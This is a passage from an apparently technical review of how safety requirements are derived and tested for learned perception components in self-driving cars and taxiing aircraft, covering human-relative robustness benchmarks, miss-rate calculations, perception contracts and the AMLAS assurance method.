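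0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 50% = 99.5%

On a yes-or-no question, 50% accuracy is no better than chance. A component whose accuracy on clean images is also 99.5% would pass, even though its accuracy is only 50% in the heaviest frost that people can see through.

For people, the study instead tested accuracy interval by interval and ended the range where accuracy dropped, so a narrow enough interval would have exposed this kind of failure in a person. The same rule could apply to components, with a limit on errors in every interval. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed an even spread of settings and that a different spread might suit a particular application, such as one in the tropics, where heavy snow matters less. Matching the test to the local weather makes the average more realistic, but it gives rare, severe conditions even less weight.

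### Whether people are a good enough standard

A human standard can also replace the component's own baseline. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that since nobody can fully specify a task such as recognising stop signs, what people do in practice has to count as correct. He suggests measuring human experts' recall and precision and requiring the machine to match or beat both. He guesses that each is about 99% for stop signs. This sets an absolute minimum, so a poor component cannot pass.

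Berry adds that acceptable scores depend on how the output is used. In his example, a program searches 1,000 images, of which 200 contain a stop sign. It returns 400 images, and 190 of them contain one, so its recall is 95% and its precision 47.5%. That is useful for collecting training data, because people can check 400 images instead of 1,000 and remove the 210 wrong ones. In a car, the same false alarms would cause needless stops and rear-end collisions.

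He also claims that a car whose recall and precision match human levels will have no more accidents than a human driver. This does not follow, because two drivers with the same miss rate can differ greatly in safety if one briefly misses distant signs and the other misses nearby ones until it is too late. People also slow down when they can't see well, and a component with human-level recall helps only if the rest of the car responds to poor visibility in the same way.

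At night, human sight is a weak standard. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) collects measurements of how far away people detect objects on railway tracks. At night, they typically detected a two-square-metre rectangle with 30% contrast at 180 m, but a 0.4-square-metre one only at 60 m. With 8% contrast, they had to be closer than 60 m to detect even the larger one. The same paper reports an estimate that human drivers avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility, with a confidence interval from 16% to 40%. The figure must be low partly because trains take so long to stop, but a driverless train that matched it would still hit most of the obstacles.

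People also find it hard to judge what pedestrians will do at night. In *NightSteps* (2026), participants watched 115 night-time video clips from six cities and predicted whether a pedestrian would cross. They were right 88% of the time but missed about one crossing in seven. This miss rate applies to predicting intentions, not detecting people, but it shows that a system "as good as a person" can still make frequent errors.

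The principle applies only when people can see the object. It sets no requirement for the component when low sun blinds a driver, or when a pedestrian in dark clothing is invisible beyond the headlights. Hu and colleagues describe human performance as the minimum to expect, which is the right way to read the principle. When a car has to stop for people whom no driver could see in time, engineers must derive the requirement from an analysis of the car.

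The human standard applies least well to lidar and radar. People have no natural ability to read lidar point clouds or radar signals, so there is no human-tolerated range for missing points or radar interference. VIF doesn't fill this gap because it measures images. An engineer could still apply the principle to the car's perception as a whole. If a person looking through the windscreen can see a pedestrian in fog, the combined output of camera, lidar and radar should include that pedestrian. This requirement doesn't specify how much degradation each sensor has to withstand.

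Hu and colleagues concede that human performance may seem too hard a standard for machines to match, but they keep it for the sake of a fair comparison. They suggest that training on the full range of changes might enable a component to meet it. They also say their budget limited them to testing few transformations and object classes.

### Scoring against the human curve

Much of the same team later addressed some of these weaknesses. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, collected answers from 7,718 participants on 14 kinds of image corruption, with 16 categories to choose from instead of two. They plotted accuracy against Δv for people and for 21 models, over the whole range from 0 to 1. Their main index subtracts the model's shortfall:

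human-relative index = 1 − (area where the human curve lies above the model's) / (area under the human curve)

The index is 1 only if the model is at least as accurate as people at every level of change. A weak model can no longer pass by matching its own weak baseline. A separate index covers the cases where the model is more accurate than people, so being more accurate in light noise can't offset being less accurate in heavy noise.

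A narrow failure still has little effect on the index. If people score 90% throughout and a model matches them except over 1% of the range, where it scores 50%, the index is 1 − 0.004/0.9, or about 0.996, which nobody could distinguish from 1 in a real experiment. Engineers have to look at the curve itself or set a limit for each level.

For Gaussian noise, none of the 21 models matched human accuracy over the whole range of visual change (Δv), though the best three were more accurate than people once Δv exceeded 0.85. Three models gave answers as stable as people's. The gap between models and people was widest for blur. Shen and colleagues also found that ImageNet-C covers only 44% of the range of visual change for frost, because it uses five fixed settings. Two models with almost the same score on such a benchmark can perform differently in the part of the range it leaves out.

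They also tested whether training could close the gap. After they retrained a standard ResNet-50 on about 12,000 corrupted images, its index for accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.69 for frost and from 0.57 to 0.77 for glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass. These are large gains for a small experiment, but the model still falls well short of human performance.

People responded almost identically to four kinds of noise, and likewise to five kinds of blur, so one human experiment can cover each group. Most models, however, performed better under heavy uniform noise than under heavy Gaussian noise, even though an average person would struggle to tell the two apart. A team can therefore run fewer human experiments but still has to test the component on each kind of noise.

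### From naming a picture to finding a person

A car has to locate objects as well as name them. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extend the requirements to object detection by splitting the task in two:

precision of detection = precision of localisation × precision of classification once located

Participants perform the two tasks separately, each under a time limit, and each task gets its own human-tolerated range. According to the project's documentation page *Reliability Requirements*, researchers estimate one range from precision and another from recall, then use the smaller one. The experiments covered only artificial frost and brightness changes (*Human Experiment*, another documentation page).

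A detector that meets both partial requirements also meets the requirement for detection as a whole, because if neither factor falls, their product cannot fall. But a detector can meet the overall requirement while failing a partial one. Suppose that in light frost, localisation improves from 0.90 to 0.95 while classification drops from 0.80 to 0.78. The product rises from 0.72 to 0.74, so the detector meets the overall requirement but fails the one for classification.

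The team checked 13 widely used detectors, according to the programme of the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE (2023). Two of them had the same average precision for detecting people, 0.39, but met the partial requirements to different degrees, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Partial requirement | R101-C4-3x | R101-DC5-3x |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Classification once located | 0.84 | 0.73 |

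An engineer who wants the car to brake for any obstacle might prefer the detector that is better at localisation. If the software predicts an object's path from its label, as Uber's did in Tempe, classification matters more.

### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

Newer models have closed much of the gap in accuracy. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that huge web training sets already contain blur, noise and compression, so a model's good results on ImageNet-C may only reflect familiarity with them. They designed six artificial distortions that hardly occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles of other pictures, and compared 19 people in a laboratory with 58 vision models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best models matched or beat the best people on most of the distortions, but people did better than every model on the strongest version of one that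 breaks the image into bent vertical lines.

This differs from Shen and colleagues' finding a year earlier that no model fully matched people. The two studies used different distortions, and Li and colleagues gave the machines an advantage by picking the best model for each distortion from a large field. But they also helped the people by using the best person's score instead of an average one and letting people look for 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2. On balance, the result is good evidence that the best models now rival people at naming distorted objects. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are several generations old, so the comparison probably understates what current models can do.

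A model can match human accuracy and still fail on different images. Li and colleagues measured how much the failures of models and people overlap, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means identical failures, and found values from 0 to 0.4. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) ranked distortions by how much they reduce human accuracy. They found that models typically beat people on easy images, but people often did better under heavy blur. No model's errors were as similar to people's as people's were to one another's.

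This matters because the principle concerns individual images, whereas the requirements compare averages. Suppose that people recognise 90% of a set of frosty images and a component recognises 95%, and that their errors are independent. The component beats people on average, but it still misses 5% of the images that people get right. "If a human can see it, so should the system" is false for every one of those. A requirement closer to the principle would limit the component's miss rate among the objects that people recognise:

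miss rate given human success = objects that people recognise and the component misses / objects that people recognise

To check it, a team needs human answers for each test image, which costs more than reusing a general limit.

General-purpose models that answer questions about pictures also lose accuracy when image quality falls. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, kept 86% of its clean-image accuracy when the images were corrupted. Versions with extra training in step-by-step reasoning kept between 83% and 86%, so the extra training did not improve robustness. The questions covered charts, documents and mathematics as well as ordinary scenes, so these figures don't apply to pedestrian detection.

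For driving, *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that detection was least stable at night, when a detector still recognized a nearby vehicle but missed pedestrians and buses around it. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) tested three detectors against the same minimum score at 4,201 combinations of fog and low light. At one combination, the only detector to fail was the one with the best score in clear conditions.

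When the same study used measurements of one detector to predict where another would fail, the error rate at untested combinations rose from 0.95% to 34.50%. A human-tolerated range can apply to many detectors because it describes people, but each detector needs its own tests to show where in that range it fails.

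## Deriving perception requirements from what the vehicle can tolerate

A car's speed, its brakes and the software that acts on its detections determine how far away it must detect a person and how often it may fail to. Experiments on human vision measure none of these, so engineers derive the requirements for the perception component from what the vehicle has to do.

### Stopping for a pedestrian at a crossing

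Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, work through a small example. A self-driving car approaches a pedestrian crossing on a British road in daylight, and the requirement on the whole car is that it stops at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. From this they derive requirements for the component that finds pedestrians in the camera images:

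| Label | Requirement on the component |
|---|---|
| RQ1 | When the car is 50 m from the crossing, identify pedestrians on or close to it, in their correct position |
| RQ1.1 | Miss an object in no more than 1 of 5 frames |
| RQ1.2 | Place each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position |
| RQ2 | Perform as required in every situation within the ODD |
| RQ3 | Perform as required despite defined failures elsewhere in the system |

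Gauerhof and colleagues estimate that the car needs around 50 m to stop. They assume a top speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking on a damp road, which slows the car by 20 km/h every second. At that rate the car stops in 3 seconds, but its average speed while braking is 30 km/h, so it covers only 25 m. A car that stayed at 60 km/h for 3 seconds would cover 50 m, so they may have left the deceleration out of their calculation.

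The requirement can still be right, because the detection distance has to include more than the braking:

detection distance = speed × (time to confirm the detection + time to start braking) + braking distance + gap left before the crossing

At 60 km/h, the car covers the other 25 m in 1.5 seconds. If it must stop 3 m short of the crossing, it has 1.3 seconds to confirm the detection, plan the stop and apply the brakes. The camera takes 30 images per second, or about 40 in that time. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan et al., 2026) cites average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated cars tested in California, so 50 m is enough on the damp road in this example.

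This detection distance is too short on a slippery road. Vassilev and colleagues calculate the braking distance in metres as s²/(250 × f), where s is the speed in km/h and f is the friction between tyres and road. With a reaction time of 0.9 seconds, a car travelling at 60 km/h needs 34 m to stop on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) but 73 m on very wet asphalt (f = 0.25). The ODD in the crossing example allows variable weather, so either the required detection distance has to increase as the road gets slippery or the car has to slow down, in this case to about 48 km/h.

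RQ1.1 allows a detector to miss one frame in five because the next component in the chain ignores changes that last for a single frame. However, its wording also permits longer gaps. A detector that misses a pedestrian in six consecutive frames and finds her in the next 24 has missed exactly one frame in five, but the car has travelled 3.3 m without detecting her. To match its justification, the limit has to apply to every run of five frames. Hardly any detector could then meet it without exception. If a detector misses 1% of frames independently, about one run in 1,000 contains two or more misses. RQ1.1 doesn't specify how often the component may exceed the limit.

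The 50 cm in RQ1.2 is a judgement about what leaves a sufficient safety margin. It interacts with the assumption that only people within one metre of the crossing intend to cross. A pedestrian standing 80 cm from the crossing could appear 130 cm away without violating RQ1.2, and the car would not react to her. To cover everyone within one metre, the planning software has to react to anyone who appears to be within 1.5 metres.

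RQ2 covers the whole ODD in one sentence, so a team can test it only after splitting it into robustness requirements with stated ranges. Gauerhof and colleagues instead turn it mainly into requirements on the training data.

They also assume, to keep the example concrete, that pedestrians cross only at the crossing. Uber's software in Tempe also failed to account for pedestrians crossing elsewhere. Calculating distances and miss rates more carefully would not have fixed this, because anything missing from the vehicle-level requirement is also missing from the perception requirements derived from it.

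### From a safety objective to a miss rate

The crossing example derives a distance from the car's braking but sets its error rate by judgement. Pai instead calculates the error rate, starting from a safety objective (the highest acceptable probability of a hazardous failure) set by analysing the whole system. His example is the "no entry" sign detector for taxiing aircraft.

The aircraft's motion determines how many images the network gets. The system must work at a taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 m/s), with a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react and a deceleration of 6 m/s², and it must detect signs from at most 85 m away. The aircraft travels 46 m while the pilot reacts and another 20 m while braking. That leaves 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, enough for 12 images at about ten per second.

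The safety objective depends on how serious a missing warning would be. The pilot is still the main safeguard, so the analysis classes a missing warning as a minor failure, for which US aviation guidance accepts a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to failures of its parts, allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the learned component misses. The analysis assumes that an aircraft encounters two signs per flight on average, so it halves this figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, which allows the component to miss one sign in 5,000.

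It reports a sign if it has detected one in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if 7 or more images fail. If each image fails with probability p, independently of the others, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution:

P(sign missed) = sum over i from 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For p = 0.1 the terms are:

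| Images that fail | Probability |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4.68 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 0.32 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 9 to 12 | 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would thus miss one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the rate the objective allows. At p = 0.124, the network would only just meet the objective. Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in testing and treats 0.124 as the limit for the true rate.

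Pai's sample-size calculation uses a margin of 0.012, half the gap between these two numbers, and requires 26,393 independent images. If a network scores exactly 0.1 on those images, its true rate is very probably below 0.112. At a rate of 0.112, it would miss about one sign in 9,500.

The confirmation rule is a design choice that changes what the network must achieve. By the same formula, a system that needs 5 detections could tolerate a per-image miss rate of about 0.17, and one that needs 7 could tolerate only about 0.08. An earlier assessment of the same braking system, which used a different distribution, combined 5 detections with a miss rate of 0.19. The binomial formula gives 4 × 10⁻⁴ for that combination, twice the objective. Requiring fewer detections also lets a few false ones trigger a warning more easily. Pai leaves false alarms to future work and concedes that ignoring them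 makes his requirements too optimistic.

### When misses come together

The binomial formula assumes that the 12 images fail independently, but whatever hides the sign in one image probably hides it in the next.

Suppose a network misses 10% of signs in all 12 images, perhaps because the paint has faded, and detects the rest in every image. Its per-image miss rate is still 0.1, so it meets the requirement, but it misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times too often.

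A much milder pattern also violates the objective. Suppose that low sun raises the per-image miss rate to 0.6 in 1% of approaches, while the rate is 0.095 in the other 99%. The average is still 0.1. But in two thirds of the low-sun approaches, the network misses the sign in 7 or more of the 12 images, so overall it misses about one sign in 150, or 33 times as many as allowed.

Pai accepts that successive images are not independent, but says he assumes independence only to define the requirements. Whoever verifies the component must test it on realistic, correlated images against every requirement, including the one that limits missed signs per taxi operation to 2 × 10⁻⁴. He also argues that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so the requirements derived from them meet the objective "by construction".

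The point about verification is sound. Both networks pass the per-image requirement but would fail the per-operation one, so a team that tests against the full list would reject them. The same two networks show that the claim about construction does not hold for the per-image requirement by itself. That requirement isn't strictly necessary either. A network that always misses the sign in the four most distant images and always finds it in the other eight has a per-image miss rate of 0.33, yet it never misses a sign over a whole approach. A miss rate of 0.1 is a useful target for developers because they can measure the rate every time they retrain the network, but the evidence for safety has to come from whole approaches.

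Testing whole approaches need not require many more approaches than testing single images. By the 3/r rule, 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign would support the objective with 95% confidence, and about 34,500 would support it at the 99.9% Pai uses. His 26,393 images must also be independent, so they would have to come from nearly as many separate approaches. He notes that other statistical methods could reduce that number, and the usual normal approximation reduces it to about 6,800. But this reduction applies only to testing the per-image rate, which does not establish how often the component misses a sign.

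### From perception errors to collisions

A missed object leads to a collision only if the vehicle was on course to hit something. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, use this to connect the error rate of a car's perception to its collision rate. MTBF stands for mean time between failures, and a failure here is a collision. In its simplest form the model is a product:

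collisions per hour = perception errors per hour × probability of being in a situation where the error causes a collision

They apply it to German motorways, where drivers caused 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion km in 2019. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one such accident in about 127,000 hours of driving. They want automated cars to be 10 to 100 times better, so they aim for at least a million hours between such accidents.

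They leave out false alarms, because in their traffic data a false alarm would have to cause more than a second of emergency braking to do serious harm. Even then, at 130 km/h, the car behind would have to be less than 20 m away. For missed vehicles, they count a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead is braking, or if the car is catching up with it and less than five seconds from hitting it. The frequencies come from 150 hours of traffic filmed by drones:

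| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 19.9%, so about one severe miss in five would end in a collision. To achieve a million hours between severe collisions, the perception component can make at most one severe miss in about 200,000 hours.

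This makes the requirement five times looser than the objective for the car, so by the 3/r rule a team would need a fifth as much evidence. It would need 600,000 hours of recordings without a severe miss instead of 3 million hours of driving without a severe collision. That is still a lot of recordings, but the team can reuse them to test new software.

The product assumes that perception errors and dangerous situations occur independently, but heavy rain could easily cause both. With these figures, the assumption could understate the collision rate by at most a factor of five, which would happen if every miss occurred in a dangerous situation. The error could be much larger where dangerous situations are rarer.

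Oboril and colleagues also used the model in reverse, to estimate a collision rate from a detector's errors. They tested PointPillars, an academic lidar detector that finds about 90% of objects, on 1.4 hours of recordings. It made three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. Counting every frame as a separate error gives 12.1 errors per hour and a severe collision every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss as one error gives a severe collision every 2.3 hours. The recordings contain five frames per second, so if errors are counted by frame, a detector running at ten frames per second would have twice the error rate for the same misses. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that the model treats each frame as a new situation, and they plan to include the duration of errors.

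The result is an illustration, not an estimate for any real car. The recordings replaced motorway data, too little of which existed, and the calculation assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still. A real car would also combine several sensors. The more serious limitation for setting requirements is that the drones filmed human drivers. An automated car that keeps a longer distance would get into fewer dangerous situations and could tolerate more errors.

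### Weighting errors by danger

The collision model counts only errors that matter, but it needs traffic statistics. Volk and colleagues instead account for danger in the test score, which runs from 0 to 1. The score starts from ordinary measures of how many objects the component finds and how precisely it locates them. It falls if the component takes too long to detect an object or misses one that the car might hit.

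The method predicts where everything will be during the car's braking time plus 10%, and treats a missed object as critical if it would come closer than a calculated safety distance. It then estimates the impact speed and multiplies the score for that frame by a factor based on the likely harm: 0.9 for almost none, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death.

In one street scene, a detector finds five of nine objects and raises no false alarms, so its precision is 100% and its recall 55.6%. Two of the four missed objects are critical, and one of these is a cyclist whom the car would probably kill. The safety score is 0. (Volk and colleagues increased the speeds in this scene to create the collision course.)

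The score can also change which detector looks best. The table compares three older detectors on real street recordings and in a simulated motorway scene. Mean average precision is a common summary of recall and precision:

| Detector | Street: mean average precision | Street: safety score | Motorway: recall | Motorway: safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
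| RRC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

On the street recordings, Faster R-CNN does clearly better than YOLOv3 by the usual measure but slightly worse on safety. On the motorway, RRC finds only 4% of the objects but still gets the highest safety score, because it finds more of the objects the car could hit than the other detectors do.

These comparisons are informative, but the score is hard to use as a requirement. Volk and colleagues chose the four factors by dividing the range into steps rather than using accident data, and they avoided stricter values so that the score would not drop too fast. They call any score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good", and YOLOv3 scored in that range on the street recordings even though it missed 40% of the objects. A fatal miss that lasts only a few frames may also barely lower the score for a long recording. Since the score isn't a probability, nobody can check it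 against an objective such as 2 × 10⁻⁴. A separate limit on the miss rate for critical objects would be easier to justify.

### Perception contracts

Counting misses works for a component that either detects an object or does not. Many components instead estimate a quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead, and their estimates are always slightly wrong. For these, engineers can ask how large the error can get before the vehicle becomes unsafe. A perception contract is a bound on perception error within which the system's controller is shown to remain safe.

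Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, give a formal definition. Let x be the true state of the vehicle, such as its position and heading, and e the environment, such as the light. The perception component returns an estimate h(x, e). A contract M assigns to each state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates, and it has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: h(x, e) lies in M(x) for every state and environment in the stated ranges.
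- Correctness: the vehicle stays safe whichever estimates from M(x) its controller receives.

If both conditions hold, the vehicle is safe in those environments. Larger sets make conformance easier to achieve but the other condition harder to meet, because they may include estimates that would steer the vehicle into danger.

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, apply the idea to lane keeping, under the name "abstraction". A small electric vehicle drives at 2.8 m/s along a simulated straight lane 4 m wide. From camera images, a network called LaneNet estimates the vehicle's distance d from the centre of the lane and the angle ψ between its heading and the lane. Every tenth of a second, the controller sets the steering:

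steering angle = ψ + arctan(0.45 × d / 2.8), limited to 35° either way

The tracking error is the size of the same expression, calculated from the true values. It is zero when the vehicle is centred and straight. The tracking error must never increase from one step to the next, which is enough to keep the vehicle in its lane.

These constants can be used to calculate how much perception error the controller tolerates. If the vehicle is 1.2 m off centre and pointing 15° further outwards, the network's heading estimate can be wrong by about 22° and the controller will still steer back strongly enough to reduce the tracking error. If the vehicle is only 5 cm off centre and parallel to the lane, a heading estimation error of half a degree can make it steer the wrong way. A single error limit for the whole lane would be needlessly strict at the edge or too loose in the middle, so the limit in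 the contract depends on the vehicle's state.

### Building a contract from data

Hsieh and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into cells, 160 in the finest version. For each cell they generated at least 300 simulated images, on roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. To find the centre of the set M(x), they fitted a straight-line relation between the true values and LaneNet's estimates, which captures any systematic bias. They then used the controller's code and the equations of motion to find the largest radius around that centre within which no estimate led to a violation. Finally, they confirmed with CBMC, a program checker, that the controller and the vehicle model met the requirement for every estimate within the radius.

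Hsieh and colleagues first calculated how much perception error the vehicle could tolerate, then measured how often LaneNet stayed within that limit. In several of the finest cells, it did so for over 90% of test images. In cells where the tracking error was close to zero, it almost never did, because the permitted perception error there also approaches zero. They consider this harmless when the vehicle is already centred and straight. In those states, requiring that the tracking error never increase is stricter than necessary for safety. They found the same pattern with a farm robot that drives between rows of crops.

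Li and colleagues worked from the data towards the vehicle. Their main example is an aircraft that lands by camera. It begins 2.3 km from the touchdown point and has to stay inside a series of shrinking boxes on the way down. Their algorithm runs in a loop:

1. Sample positions and lighting conditions, and record what the perception component estimates.
2. Fit a contract wide enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates.
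3. Calculate every position that the aircraft could reach if the estimates stay within the contract.
4. If all these positions lie inside the boxes, stop. If some lie outside, divide the starting positions into smaller groups, remove the lighting conditions that cause large errors, and repeat. If the aircraft is certain to leave the boxes, report a counterexample.

The goal was a contract that at least 90% of estimates would conform to, with a statistical margin of one percentage point and 99.9% confidence. That required about 34,500 samples, and the study used 40,000. After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a contract that kept the aircraft inside the boxes, and 92.4% of the sampled estimates conformed to it.

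It removed most of the dim settings, along with a region of nearly normal brightness in which glare from a low sun hid the runway markings. It kept some dim settings because the sun lit the runway well enough. Few engineers would have drawn that boundary by hand, and it can be written directly into the ODD. In 10 random simulations under the excluded conditions, the aircraft left the boxes eight times.

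### Where the guarantee stops

These studies prove that the modelled vehicle stays safe if the estimates stay within the contract, but they do not prove that the estimates will do so. Hsieh and colleagues consider a formal proof of this conformance hard if not impossible, because nobody can describe mathematically how light, road surface and weather determine an image. They instead measure the share of estimates that conform, and warn against reading it as the probability that the vehicle is safe.

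Li and colleagues ran 30 simulated landings under the approved conditions, and 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates conformed. The other 410, an average of 14 per landing, did not. The theorem requires every estimate to conform, so it does not apply to a typical landing in the study. All 30 landings were still safe, probably because the aircraft recovers from isolated bad estimates. But the evidence that landings are safe comes from the simulations, and by the 3/r rule, 30 safe landings support only the claim that fewer than one in ten fails.

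*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a contract while the vehicle is driving. The true state is unknown during driving, so the method reverses the contract. A second network takes the estimate and lists the states that could have produced it, and the controller acts as if the most dangerous of these were true. For example, if the camera estimates that the car ahead is 30 m away but is often wrong by 10 m in fog, the controller assumes the car is closer.

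They tested this in a driving simulator on 54 combinations of road, weather and controller, in which a car had to keep its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. With real detectors, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe. The other 45 ended with a collision or with the car outside its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the runs by only 2.8% on average. In the remaining 12, the list of possible states at some point did not include the true state, so the condition for the proof did not hold. On test data, the list contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

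The 33 recovered runs are a large practical gain, but the 12 failures show what the theorem does not guarantee. Given a proof about the controller, the safety argument depends entirely on whether the perception component conforms to its requirement, and conformance is checked with the same kind of sampled data as any other test of a learned component.

Conformance measured in one setting may also not hold in another. Li and colleagues state that their guarantee makes sense only if conditions in use match those in which they drew the samples. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats this as a separate problem, in which a team that has proved a guarantee from samples must then validate it for the place of deployment. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), Estornell, Jung and Everett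 calculate how geometric changes alter the image, so they rely less on sampling. Their proofs hold for the changes they model, which do not include a dirty lens or an unfamiliar object.

A contract of this form handles a missed pedestrian poorly, because a bound on the error in her position cannot apply when the component reports nobody. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace the fixed bound with a range of probabilities. They estimate from labelled data how likely a detector is to report an obstacle in each state, widen the estimate to allow for limited data and for differences within a state, and calculate a lower limit on the probability that the car brakes in time. They prove that the model is conservative with high probability, and they tested it on automatic braking with the detector YOLO11 in a simulator. If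 the states in such a model record only distance and speed, the model treats successive misses at a given distance and speed as independent. The calculated probability of braking in time would then be too high for a pedestrian whose dark coat hides her in every frame.

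## Developing and testing a component against stated requirements

Once engineers have derived distances and error limits for a perception component, a development team has to use them to prepare data, train a network and test it. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, organises this work into six stages. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes what a team writes, builds and checks in each stage, and how it uses the results in the safety case. A failed check can send the team back to any earlier stage.

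### A stop sign requirement in six stages

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, follow a requirement on stop signs through the method. They start from the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that would be acceptable, perhaps judged against a careful human driver, and the number of signs a car passes in that distance. Taking the frame rate and braking distance into account as well, they require the detector to find any stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 m of it. The table shows what happens next, with details of deployment from Hawkins and colleagues:

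| Stage | Written | Built | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Safety requirements: find signs in 95% of frames, report a non-existent sign in under 1% of frames, place signs within 1.2 m | – | Left to the safety case for the whole car |
| 2. Requirements | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, in stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign | – | By expert review or simulation, whether this score is enough for the safety requirements |
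| 3. Data | Data requirements, such as UK signs only | German images without the signs that the UK lacks, plus synthetic heavy rain | The datasets, against the data requirements |
| 4. Learning | Log of design decisions | Many candidate networks, starting from the weights of a truck's perception system | The candidates, on test data that training did not use |
| 5. Verification | Log of how the verification data stayed hidden from the developers | A separate, harder dataset | The chosen network, against every requirement |
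| 6. Deployment | Expected errors and assumptions, such as a minimum light level | The network installed in the car, with monitors | The whole car, in set scenarios |

AMLAS starts from safety requirements derived from an analysis of the whole vehicle, and the safety case records their correctness as an assumption. The six AMLAS stages do not correct omissions in that analysis.

The requirement can also become weaker when the team translates it into a machine-learning score. Average precision combines recall and precision over all cut-offs. A detector that never finds 8% of stop signs, but finds the rest without a false alarm, has an average precision of 0.92. It meets the required minimum of 0.90 but misses more than the 5% that the safety requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues ask for a justification that a detector with the required score will also meet the safety requirements, and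 in stage 4 they compare the candidates directly on misses and false alarms. Keeping the limits on misses and false alarms as separate requirements would be simpler and safer.

The stated ranges, with four levels each of rain, fog and glare and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage, give 1,728 combinations. By the 3/r rule, showing a miss rate below 5% in each would take 60 independent signs per combination without a miss, or over 100,000 signs in total. Some combinations cannot occur, and a team may justify leaving others out. The verification set therefore concentrates on realistic but difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, and doesn't have to be balanced.

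In stage 4, the limits on misses and false alarms also counter pipeline underspecification, because the team can use them to choose between candidate networks.

Paterson and colleagues suggest increasing the strength of artificial fog until the network violates its requirement. In their illustrative plot, this happens at a strength of 0.5. This number is useful only after someone converts it to metres of visibility and compares it with the fog in the ODD.

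*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case, built with AMLAS, for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency braking system. The method requires 34 items of evidence, which is a lot of documentation for one component. A finished safety case shows that a team can complete the method, but does not show that the resulting system fails less often than one developed without it.

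### What the data must contain

Gauerhof and colleagues covered the data stage in more detail for their pedestrian crossing example, using an earlier version of the same process. They derived 14 data requirements (RQ4 to RQ17) and grouped them under four properties. Relevant data resemble the inputs the component will receive in use, complete data cover the full range of those inputs, accurate data have correct labels, and balanced data do not under-represent any important class or feature.

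They then audited JAAD, a public dataset of pedestrians recorded during 240 hours of driving in North America and Eastern Europe, for a car that is to drive in the UK:

| Property | Requirement | Contents of JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | RQ4, RQ5: roads seen from a vehicle, with UK types of crossing | No UK locations and no pelican crossings (a British type with push-button lights) |
| Relevant | RQ6: the kinds of people who use UK crossings | Children and a man with a buggy, but no disabled people, no variety of skin colour, no umbrellas or waterproof jackets |
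| Relevant | RQ7, RQ8: image format and camera position like the car's | Close enough |
| Complete | RQ9: the environmental conditions in the ODD | Some rain and snow, but no fog or sunset |
| Complete | RQ10: a range of pedestrians | Various ages, heights and walking speeds, but nobody running |
| Complete | RQ11: all distances up to the one at which the car must decide | Mostly people very close to the car, few as far away as 50 m |
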